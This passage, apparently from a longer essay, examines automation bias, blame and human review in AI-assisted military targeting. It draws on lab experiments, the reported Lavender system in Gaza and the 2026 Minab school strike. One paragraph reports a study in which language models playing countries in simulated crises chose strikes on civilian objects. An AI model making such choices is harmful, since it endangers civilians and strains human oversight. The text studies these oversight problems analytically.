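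Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested how much a computer should help with this choice. Sixty-four engineering students trained for about ninety minutes and passed a quiz on the display. They then worked with a printed table of missile data. In one version, icons also marked the computer's suggested solutions, so that Cummings and Guerlain could test whether the suggestions made decisions faster or more accurate. They concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and that the suggestions carried a risk of automation bias, so the design kept automation of the final choice to a minimum.

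They still wanted the computer to do part of the work. It could list the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, because that requires applying fixed rules. Choosing the best one could depend on things the computer had no data about, such as an intelligence report that another target would soon appear. A person who starts from a recommended missile may never consider that report.

The students worked on paper and did only two trials each, so the experiment is weak evidence about a control room in wartime. But it is one of the few to use a targeting decision, and it led Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, to urge designers of military interfaces to consider accountability as well as automation.

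### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, a thousand each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

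In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice, which they could accept or ignore. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Their reaction to AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Other things being equal, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per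 cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every one right.

Some people who changed their answers were correcting a mistake, so the curve shows who follows an algorithm's advice and only indirectly who follows it too much. Background in AI also explained very little of the variation between individual answers, so an army could not pick good reviewers by giving applicants a quiz about AI.

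The procedure also differs from most targeting work because participants had to form an opinion before they received the machine's answer. The officer in the invented strike, by contrast, saw the words "command post" before she looked at the house.

### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the aircraft task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were also 25 or under and had been to university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

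Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Many of these rounds contained good advice, which could not mislead anyone. When they counted only the rounds with bad advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the figures were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

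Cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it had not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's reliability. But the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the label, so cadets gained nothing by trusting the "tested" adviser. An officer who believes a contractor's assurance about testing may also gain nothing by it.

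The comparison cannot show that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The whole result depends on 20 errors by cadets. The cadets were also answering a survey for a small bonus in a politics course, under conditions very different from those of an officer in the tenth hour of a shift.

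Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They found it in about 45 per cent of rounds for both cadets and civilians, but this figure is doubtful. They report counting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet the analysis contains 516 cadet rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 expected from 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine experimental conditions. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to reject. For the same reason, the rates for bad advice probably leave out people who made a mistake by themselves and stuck to it when the AI agreed.

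They also give the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion because, they say, Aegis had identified flight 655 as civilian and the crew rejected this. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The crew overlooked its altitude data, which is a different mistake.

The West Point results confirm that people sometimes abandon a correct judgment because a machine disagrees, but they did so far less often than the 65 per cent among Skitka's students. Much of the difference may be due to the procedures. The cadets had already committed themselves to an answer and had nothing else to do, whereas the students were busy with a joystick when the instruction arrived. If so, an army might reduce automation bias by having reviewers record their own view of a target before showing them the software's. This would take longer, and no reviewer could do it for a hundred targets a night.

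None of these experiments used advice from a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what such models would choose if they made the decisions themselves. In 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for the countries involved. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90. Newer models have since replaced all three. No person reviewed the models' choices, so the study gives an idea of how many bad recommendations could reach a reviewer, but not of how many the reviewer would catch. A language model can also produce a fluent argument for a bad target, which could make the error harder to notice than if the reviewer saw only a score of 87.

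### What improves detection

Armed forces often respond to a mistake by adding a second approver or an instruction to check. Skitka tested both in another experiment with the flight simulator. Some of the 144 students worked alone and others in pairs, with both members responsible for watching for events. Half of the students saw the word "verify" next to every instruction from the computer. Each student also received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the computer against the gauges, others that they must, and the rest learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

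Neither a second person nor the word "verify" made a measurable difference. Students who had to check the computer followed an average of 3.3 of the six false instructions, not reliably fewer than the 3.8 among students with ordinary training. Only the training about errors helped, reducing the number to 2.6, but it made students no better at noticing what the computer had missed.

In terms of the targeting calculation, the training about errors raised d from 0.36 to 0.57. If reviewers in a targeting cell improved by the same amount, and 90 per cent of their refusals took effect in time, they would prevent about 51 of every 100 wrong strikes instead of 32. That is a large gain for a short lesson, but it may not last beyond one session or carry over to a different task.

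The result for pairs is evidence against trying to improve safety by requiring more signatures. One student in each of Skitka's pairs also had to do arithmetic, so a second person with no other duties might have helped more. But a second approver in a real headquarters usually has other duties too, as did the officer beside Captain Rogers on the Vincennes.

A better machine can also make its user worse at checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits the case of the Patriot crews, who had learned to trust their software. Improving the software lowers e, the share of wrong recommendations, but it may also lower d, which would offset part of the benefit.

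Explanations don't reliably help either. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people think critically and check the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal that a weapon should explain why it has chosen a target could therefore backfire if the operator can't check the explanation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends standards for how well users must understand a system before they use it. It also warns that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

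The effect of giving people more time is unclear. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers, but those rounds varied both the seconds available and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the difference cannot be attributed to time alone. Skitka's students already had reliable evidence on the screen and often failed to use it. Extra time would help only a reviewer who wanted to look at other evidence.

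People may also check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with airline pilots in a simulator. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this does not show that the feeling caused the checking. The experiment does suggest that recording an officer's name in a log will not by itself make the officer vigilant.

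The pilots also tended to remember seeing signs that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. So an officer who tells an investigator what she checked before a strike may be honest but mistaken.

### Blame after delegation

Experiments on blame measure how other people judge the person who made the decision. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher had participants play a game for money in groups of four. One player could split the points equally, or give two players nine points each and the other two only one each. This player could also leave the choice to the other player who stood to get nine. Afterwards, one of the players who stood to lose could pay to take points away from the others.

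Most of the punishment fell on whoever chose the unfair split, whether that was the first player or a delegate. First players delegated more often when punishment was possible, so at least some of them seem to have expected delegation to shift the punishment.

The game shows how a superior can avoid blame by letting somebody else decide. But it only partly supports Wu's thesis, because the delegate had complete control. The delegate was free to choose the fair split and gained money by choosing an unfair one. Punishing that person is different from punishing an officer who had eleven seconds to decide and was given a false label.

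In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied a situation closer to the officer's. They described accidents to participants in which two drivers, each either a person or a machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a person and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they would have otherwise.

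When a reviewer approves a strike on a wrong target, usually both the software and the reviewer have made an error, since the software picks the target and the reviewer fails to stop it. The result therefore fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. However, the participants read that the human had made an error, so they did not have to consider whether a reasonable person could have avoided it, which is the main question about a reviewer with little time or information. The accidents also happened on roads, where people are used to blaming drivers.

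James Igoe Walsh's *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015) used a survey experiment to test the worry that nobody will be held to account when an autonomous weapon causes civilian deaths or fails in its mission. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, and they also assigned responsibility to the people who had designed and programmed it.

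This counts against the idea that a state needs a human in the loop so that there is somebody to blame. Respondents could blame someone without one, and those they blamed had more say over the use of the weapon than a reviewer would have had. Wu could reply that a government may prefer the reviewer for that reason. A survey of the public also cannot establish whether an investigator could find the particular programmer or prove anything against them.

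Later work suggests that people can also be blamed for refusing to strike. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues described a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. The decision belonged to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent. More than 80 per cent of the participants who were willing to judge a machine thought that it should launch, and they held the human to the same standard. But the human pilot was blamed more for calling off the strike than for going ahead, and this difference was smaller for the machines. Malle and colleagues think that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command whose approval helps to justify the launch. An officer who expects the same reaction has a reason to press "approve" when she is unsure, which weakens her authority to refuse even if the rules give it to her.

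### Public support before anything goes wrong

A government also wants people to accept a weapon before it has made any mistakes, and blame experiments do not measure this kind of legitimacy. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, a thousand each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI for appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes or jamming enemy communications with drones. The other three were finding targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and destroying enemy units with a defence system that acts without human intervention.

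In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and gave the lowest rating to the autonomous defence system. The drop in support between systems with some human involvement and fully autonomous ones was larger for lethal uses. Even so, Britain was the only country where the average rating for the autonomous system, 3.89, fell below the middle of the scale. (Jungherr and colleagues put the middle at 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

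Opinions about AI in general predicted support for its military use better than opinions about war did. People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use, and people readier to use military force were somewhat more likely to. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, but people who held it tended to support the autonomous defence system less.

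These results support the part of Wu's thesis that concerns legitimacy, because an attack without human intervention is the use that people like least. But a government that removed the human would apparently lose some support rather than most of it. The survey also cannot show how much of the difference is due to the human. The six uses differed in other ways, and the question about attack options, which represents a human in the loop, did not say that a person would approve the attack or how long that person would have to decide. Respondents may have imagined a careful officer with a file of evidence. A survey that described an officer with eleven seconds to decide and a queue of thirty might find much less support.

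### An experiment that would measure both

None of the experiments described here measures both a reviewer's actual influence and the blame the reviewer received. Skitka counted errors but did not ask anyone to judge the students who made them. Awad and colleagues measured blame for errors they wrote into a story. The central claim, that people continue to hold the human responsible as the human loses control, therefore remains untested.

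A single experiment in two stages could test it. In the first stage, officers would review a series of simulated targets, some of them wrong, and approve or refuse each one. The experimenters would vary at random how long they had, say ten seconds or three minutes, and whether they saw independent video or only the software's score. Let E0 be the number of wrong strikes that would go ahead with no reviewer and E1 the number that go ahead with one. The reviewer's influence over errors is then

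(E0 − E1) / E0.

The attentive reviewer in the targeting calculation would have an influence of 0.54, and the hurried one about 0.05. The experimenters would also have to count the correct strikes each reviewer stopped.

In the second stage, other people would read the records of mistaken strikes that had gone ahead. They would divide 100 points of blame among the reviewer, the commander who set the pace, the designers of the software and whoever maintained its data. Half of these judges would see only an approval log with a name and a time. The other half would also learn how long the reviewer had and what was on the screen. Another group would read about the same strikes with no reviewer involved, to test whether removing the reviewer leaves judges unable to name anyone to blame or, as Walsh found, only moves their attention to other people.

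Suppose that reviewers with three minutes and a video receive 50 points of blame on average. If blame followed influence exactly, reviewers whose influence was a tenth as large would receive 5. Wu's thesis predicts a figure much closer to 50. If the figure stayed high only among judges who had seen nothing but the log, armed forces could reduce unfair blame by publishing the conditions in which reviewers work. If it stayed high even among judges who knew that the reviewers had only ten seconds, reviewers would also need formal protection from blame for errors they could not have caught.

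The judges should include officers who sit on real disciplinary boards, because they may judge a colleague differently from how the public would. Some reviewers should know beforehand that the judges' verdict will determine how much pay they lose. Comparing them with reviewers who face no penalty would show whether the prospect of blame makes people check more carefully, or only makes them more willing to follow the machine so that they can blame it afterwards.

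## Target lists approved in seconds in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers have described a task similar to the one in the automation bias experiments, except that the software advised them on which people to bomb in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published on 3 April 2024 in the magazines +972 and Local Call, presents their accounts and identifies some of them by an initial. The Israeli military rejects most of what they said.

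The testimony is detailed, but outsiders have had little chance to check it. The Guardian also published the accounts, but Fortune (2024) reports that +972 had shared them with the newspaper, so its coverage was not independent confirmation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found that the evidence suggested the military was using AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody could fully test the claims without access to the systems.

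### What went into the two systems

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other physical objects as targets. According to the NZ Herald, its algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media data for the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst checks each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the system had produced 100 targets in one day during the May 2021 fighting, compared with 50 per year previously. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that these figures refer to recommendations, not air strikes.

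The officers told Abraham that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned which characteristics to look for from data on known operatives. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recommends a machine of this kind and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. The book does not mention Lavender, so its examples may not be Lavender's inputs. If they are, the war would have raised many people's scores, because families who flee bombing change addresses and lose phones.

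Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, calls the method "positive-unlabeled learning" in Woodcock and Rehak's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The software receives a list of confirmed militants and data on many other people whose status nobody has confirmed. It can then estimate s, the chance that a person with certain characteristics is on the confirmed list. If c is the share of all militants who are on the list, the chance that this person is a militant is

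s / c.

With s = 0.2 and c = 0.25, the chance is 80 per cent. This calculation is valid only if the confirmed militants resemble the unconfirmed ones, as a random sample would. Lavender's probably did not. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and these were the people it now wanted to find. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained on their communications would tend to give high scores to other civilians who did similar jobs.

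### The military's defence

The fullest reply from the Israel Defense Forces is IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. According to the IDF, nobody may treat a person as a target merely because he is in the database. The IDF also says that the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to consider, and that the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion.

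Under the procedures the IDF describes, an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to attack it. Each strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. If officers follow these rules, several trained people have a chance to stop a mistake, and the software only helps them find the relevant files.

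There is a good case for such a tool. Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters, hides them among civilians, and leaves traces in many separate sources. An analyst who can see all the records about a phone together may notice that its owner has given it to somebody else. The Jerusalem Post quotes a military statement that, if anything, these tools "have minimized collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. B. preferred the software because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Analysts also make mistakes without an algorithm, as they did before the strike on the car in Kabul, when they watched the wrong man for eight hours. However, the military has not given figures for errors with and without the tools.

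The Israeli military went further in April 2024, saying that it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, in a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that found dangerous people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He may have been describing a system that predated Lavender, and he insisted that people made the final decisions.

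Much of the remaining disagreement could arise because the military describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did under pressure in a few weeks of 2023. Both accounts could be true if the army required an independent examination but accepted one that lasted twenty seconds.

### The twenty-second review

Before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. The officers told Abraham that this changed about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that it was right about Hamas affiliation in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

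For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. One officer, B., felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He estimated that he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day, and said that it does not take long to recognise a male voice.

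B. said the system listed 37,000 people at its peak. Reviewing them all at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 of them did not belong on the list. Nobody has published how many of the listed people the air force bombed, and reviewers may never have reached many of the names.

The 10 per cent error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly identified on a list of 37,000. B. said that staff lowered the required score on days when they ran out of targets, and that a looser definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The error rate on those days was presumably higher than in the sample.

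Checking for a male voice could correct very few of these errors. It would catch a militant's phone that now belonged to his wife, but not one he had given to his son, his older brother or some other man, which according to B. was how most of the mistakes happened. In the targeting calculation, the reviewer's detection rate, d, could therefore not exceed the share of wrongly listed people who were women. If that share was one in twenty, the review would catch 185 of the 3,700 errors, the same rate as the hurried reviewer in the invented example.

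The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One of them, E., says in the fuller text of the investigation, TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024), that it took place only in the first week or two. Others say that the army approved Lavender's lists only after two weeks and extended home tracking to everyone on them some weeks later. Both accounts describe a hurried review, but they imply very different numbers of people bombed after such a review.

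### How much the reviewer could change

Time is one of the four conditions for control at the moment of attack, and the reviewer lacked it largely because of a decision about what a check was worth. Unlike the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries, he faced no incoming threat. A man asleep at home would usually still be there the next night, and dozens of 20-second checks add up to less than half an hour a day. To spend 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 people, 100 analysts would have needed just over ten 12-hour days. Twenty minutes might still have been too short for a proper investigation, but it would have allowed someone to ask who was using the phone. An intelligence source who defended the practice told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

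The reviewer's information was poor for the same reason. The army had the raw intelligence, and its procedures require analysts to examine it, but the officers say nobody made them do so. A reviewer could not tell from a score and a voice that the wrong man had the phone.

The officer's authority to refuse was also limited. He could reject a target who was a woman, but the officers said they had to treat Lavender's selection of a man essentially as an order, and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. None of them describes being punished for refusing, so it is unclear what would have happened to an officer who insisted on examining the evidence.

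A refusal would probably have prevented the strike, since it came before anyone had dropped a bomb, but it would have saved only that household. An officer called C. said that if something prevented an attack, the staff moved on to the next target, and another 36,000 were waiting. The number of bombings depended more on the supply of aircraft and bombs than on any one approval.

Approval also came too early to catch changes at a target's house. An officer quoted by TRANSCEND Media Service described a target who was at home at eight in the evening but had left with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at three in the morning. Two other families with children were inside. Even if the review of the man's identity had been perfect, a final check of the house could have prevented those deaths.

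### The decisions that came before the review

Several earlier decisions determined who would die. The military disputes that some of them were ever taken.

| Decision | What the officers reported | Who took it, as far as is known | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a target | Every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank | "The army", with no officer named | Members of an armed group are lawful targets, and this policy did not change |
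| The score needed | Lower on days when targets ran out | Unnamed staff | Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Civilian deaths allowed for a junior militant | Up to 15 or 20, then 5, then more again | One officer said the army's international law department approved it | Officers assess each strike separately |
| Whom to track to their homes | One officer added about 1,200 people "of my own accord" | Sometimes fairly junior officers | There was no policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

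The army tracked people with a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when a listed person entered his family's house. The officers told Abraham that the army attacked people at home because they were easiest to find there. To save expensive bombs, it usually attacked junior targets with unguided ones, which could destroy the whole house. When the target was a senior commander, they said, the army had several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

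Officers also relied on software to estimate how many civilians were inside a house. According to TRANSCEND Media Service, the software reduced the number of pre-war residents by the share of people who had left the neighbourhood. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house for ten counted as a house for five. An estimate that was right on average could still be badly wrong for a particular building, such as one where one family had fled and three others had moved in.

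These decisions mattered more than the review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the air force attacks 1,000 listed men at home, that 100 of them are not militants, and that each attack kills five other people on average. A perfect reviewer would stop the 100 mistaken attacks and save 100 men and 500 bystanders, but the other 4,500 bystanders would still die. Lowering the permitted number of civilian deaths so that the average fell from five to two would save 3,000 bystanders, even if the review did not improve. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. He also warned against jumping to conclusions, because Israel had not given outsiders access.

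It is unclear how far up these decisions went. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber that is openly hostile to Israel, cites a later +972 investigation that describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then the military's chief of staff, reportedly said his forces had struck 1,500 approved targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000 and told him to bomb with whatever he had. If the account is accurate, it explains the pressure for more targets, but it does not show that Netanyahu knew about the 20-second checks or set a limit on civilian deaths.

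Some later claims about the scale of targeting go beyond the evidence. Woodcock and Rehak cite a figure from Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, of 850,000 targets detected in real time by the end of 2025, and infer that the military may have targeted half of Gaza's population and infrastructure. The figure also covers Lebanon, and nothing shows that these detections came from Lavender or that each was a different person or building. Woodcock and Rehak also treat the limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths as a minimum, although the officers described it as a maximum.

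### Who has answered for the strikes

The IDF's general public position is that operational commanders approve strikes, "not intelligence analysts, and certainly not technological tools". The analyst's role helps the military defend its legitimacy, as Wu would expect, because the military can answer criticism of the software by pointing to the people who check it. But the military has not publicly named or punished any reviewer over a strike that began with Lavender, so these officers have not so far become a moral crumple zone. B. and his colleagues criticised their own work anonymously before anyone else accused them.

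Assigning responsibility for a particular death would be difficult even with the approval records. After earlier assassinations, Israeli intelligence checked whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. The officers say that the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time. An investigator might therefore learn who had approved an attack on a house but find no military record of who was in it. According to TRT Haber, +972 found that when the military killed someone the software had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, an inquiry could not tell from these records whom the software had marked by mistake.

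The same report says that by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases, out of tens of thousands of attacks, and had not put any senior officer on trial. In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, the former defence minister, mainly over allegations that they had used starvation as a weapon. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks on civilians, but said the evidence allowed findings on only two incidents. Neither the warrants nor the military's own cases have established who set Lavender's threshold. A reviewer could also argue that he had honestly believed the list, although knowing about the 10 per cent would weaken that defence.

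The military acted much faster after its attack on World Central Kitchen, an American food charity. On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three of the charity's cars within a few minutes and killed seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated its route with the army. Israel called the attack a "tragic mistake", The Washington Times (2024) reported. On 5 April the military announced that its officers had broken its procedures and wrongly believed that Hamas gunmen were in the cars. It dismissed two of them, a major in charge of a brigade's fire support and a reserve colonel who was the brigade's chief of staff. It also reprimanded three senior commanders, including the head of Southern Command.

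The dismissed officers had much more control than B. describes having. Drone operators were watching the cars, and there was time to stop between missiles. Nobody has suggested that Lavender or the Gospel chose the target. In this comparison, the people who could have changed the outcome were blamed and the reviewers with almost no influence were not, which is the opposite of what Elish's idea would predict.

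Control may not be the reason, though. Six of the seven dead were foreigners, including three Britons, and their governments demanded an explanation. The charity knew who had been in each car and which route it had agreed with the army. If a man were killed because his brother had once owned his phone, his relatives would not know why. They would have to persuade the military to investigate before anybody could look for the officer who approved his name.

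## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. As in Gaza, software helped to prepare the list of targets, but the mistake predated the list by years. An American military database still described the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, long after it had become a school.

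The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although there is little doubt that it was responsible. Munitions experts told NPR (2026) that nobody else in the war was using Tomahawks. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The inquiry is unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare the officials' account with its findings. According to the officials, many small decisions together led to the disaster, and people at several stages missed a chance to prevent it.

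### How many people died

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's figures are nearly the same. Republican congressman Thomas Massie gave a total of at least 156. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* breaks that total down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of one of the teachers.

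Other totals are higher than the mission's. Military Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* gives roughly 170, citing Iranian media, and Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, gives 175. Global News reported that in the first week a separate panel of UN experts put the number of dead children alone at more than 160, which exceeds the mission's later count of everyone killed in the building. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, an Iranian-American journalist said that every figure then available came from the Iranian government or people close to it. The mission's count is the best available because it followed months of inquiry, but it may also depend partly on Iranian officials.

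Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers who worked on the base next door. Others were local children, in a town where most people belong to the Baluch minority, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### From the old record to the launch

Somebody could have changed the outcome at any of six points between the old record and the launch. The table shows how well each one is known. Pete Hegseth is the American defence secretary, and the Maven Smart System is targeting software made by the American company Palantir.

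| Point in the chain | Who could have changed it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The site kept its old classification as a Guard facility | Whoever maintained the database | Established that it had become a school; the outdated record comes from unnamed officials |
| An analyst's note of 2019 stayed in an unconnected system | The analyst's superiors, or whoever ran the two systems | Unnamed officials |
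| No civilian-protection staff checked the site | Hegseth, who cut the staff, and the planners who left them out | Cuts established, but their size at CENTCOM disputed; the missing check comes from unnamed officials |
| Washington ordered a massive opening assault | The president and the defence secretary | Scale established; its effect on the review comes from unnamed officials |
| Maven included the site in its first-day recommendations | CENTCOM's staff, and perhaps Palantir | Unnamed officials; Palantir disputes any fault in its software |
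| A person gave the final approval | That person | Asserted by CENTCOM's commander in general terms; no name or record published |

The building had once belonged to the Guard's naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground were visible in satellite images. The school had its own website. Anyone who had looked at a recent image or searched for the school's name online would have had good reason to doubt the record.

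According to Bloomberg's sources, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database that supplies targeting staff. For more than six years, the American government held information that could have saved the school, but in a place where the people choosing targets would not see it. Similarly, the correct altitude of flight 655 was available aboard the Vincennes, on a console that none of the people beside the captain checked. But the Vincennes crew had minutes to find their mistake, while somebody with access to both systems could have corrected the Minab record at any time after the analyst's 2019 entry.

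The outdated record may not have been the only reason for the attack. In *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the mission says the United States relied on, but did not properly verify, intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources do not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true, since a tip about a commander would seem more plausible to someone who already believed the building was a headquarters.

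After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon built up teams to catch this kind of error. They worked with commanders to make sure that targets were military, according to Michigan Public (2026), and helped draw up no-strike lists of schools and religious sites. Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Bloomberg's sources say that CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, while Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that it was cut to a third of its size.

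None of the remaining civilian-protection staff reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because officials had decided to keep the team out of the planning. The team's review had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory. It is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school, but it was more likely to do so than another reading of the target file, because the staff look for evidence of who lives and works in an area, which the file may not contain.

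The Trump administration ordered the assault to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy was high on CENTCOM's target list. The collapse of negotiations shortly before the attack left staff even less time, and they had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express.

Planners had a serious military reason to hurry, since Iran could hit back. It did, and a drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the next day. Speed mattered most for strikes on missile launchers and on command posts that direct an immediate response. Planners could probably have waited a day for a new photograph of a building that had stood in the same place for years, unless they were afraid of missing someone inside it.

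### What Maven does

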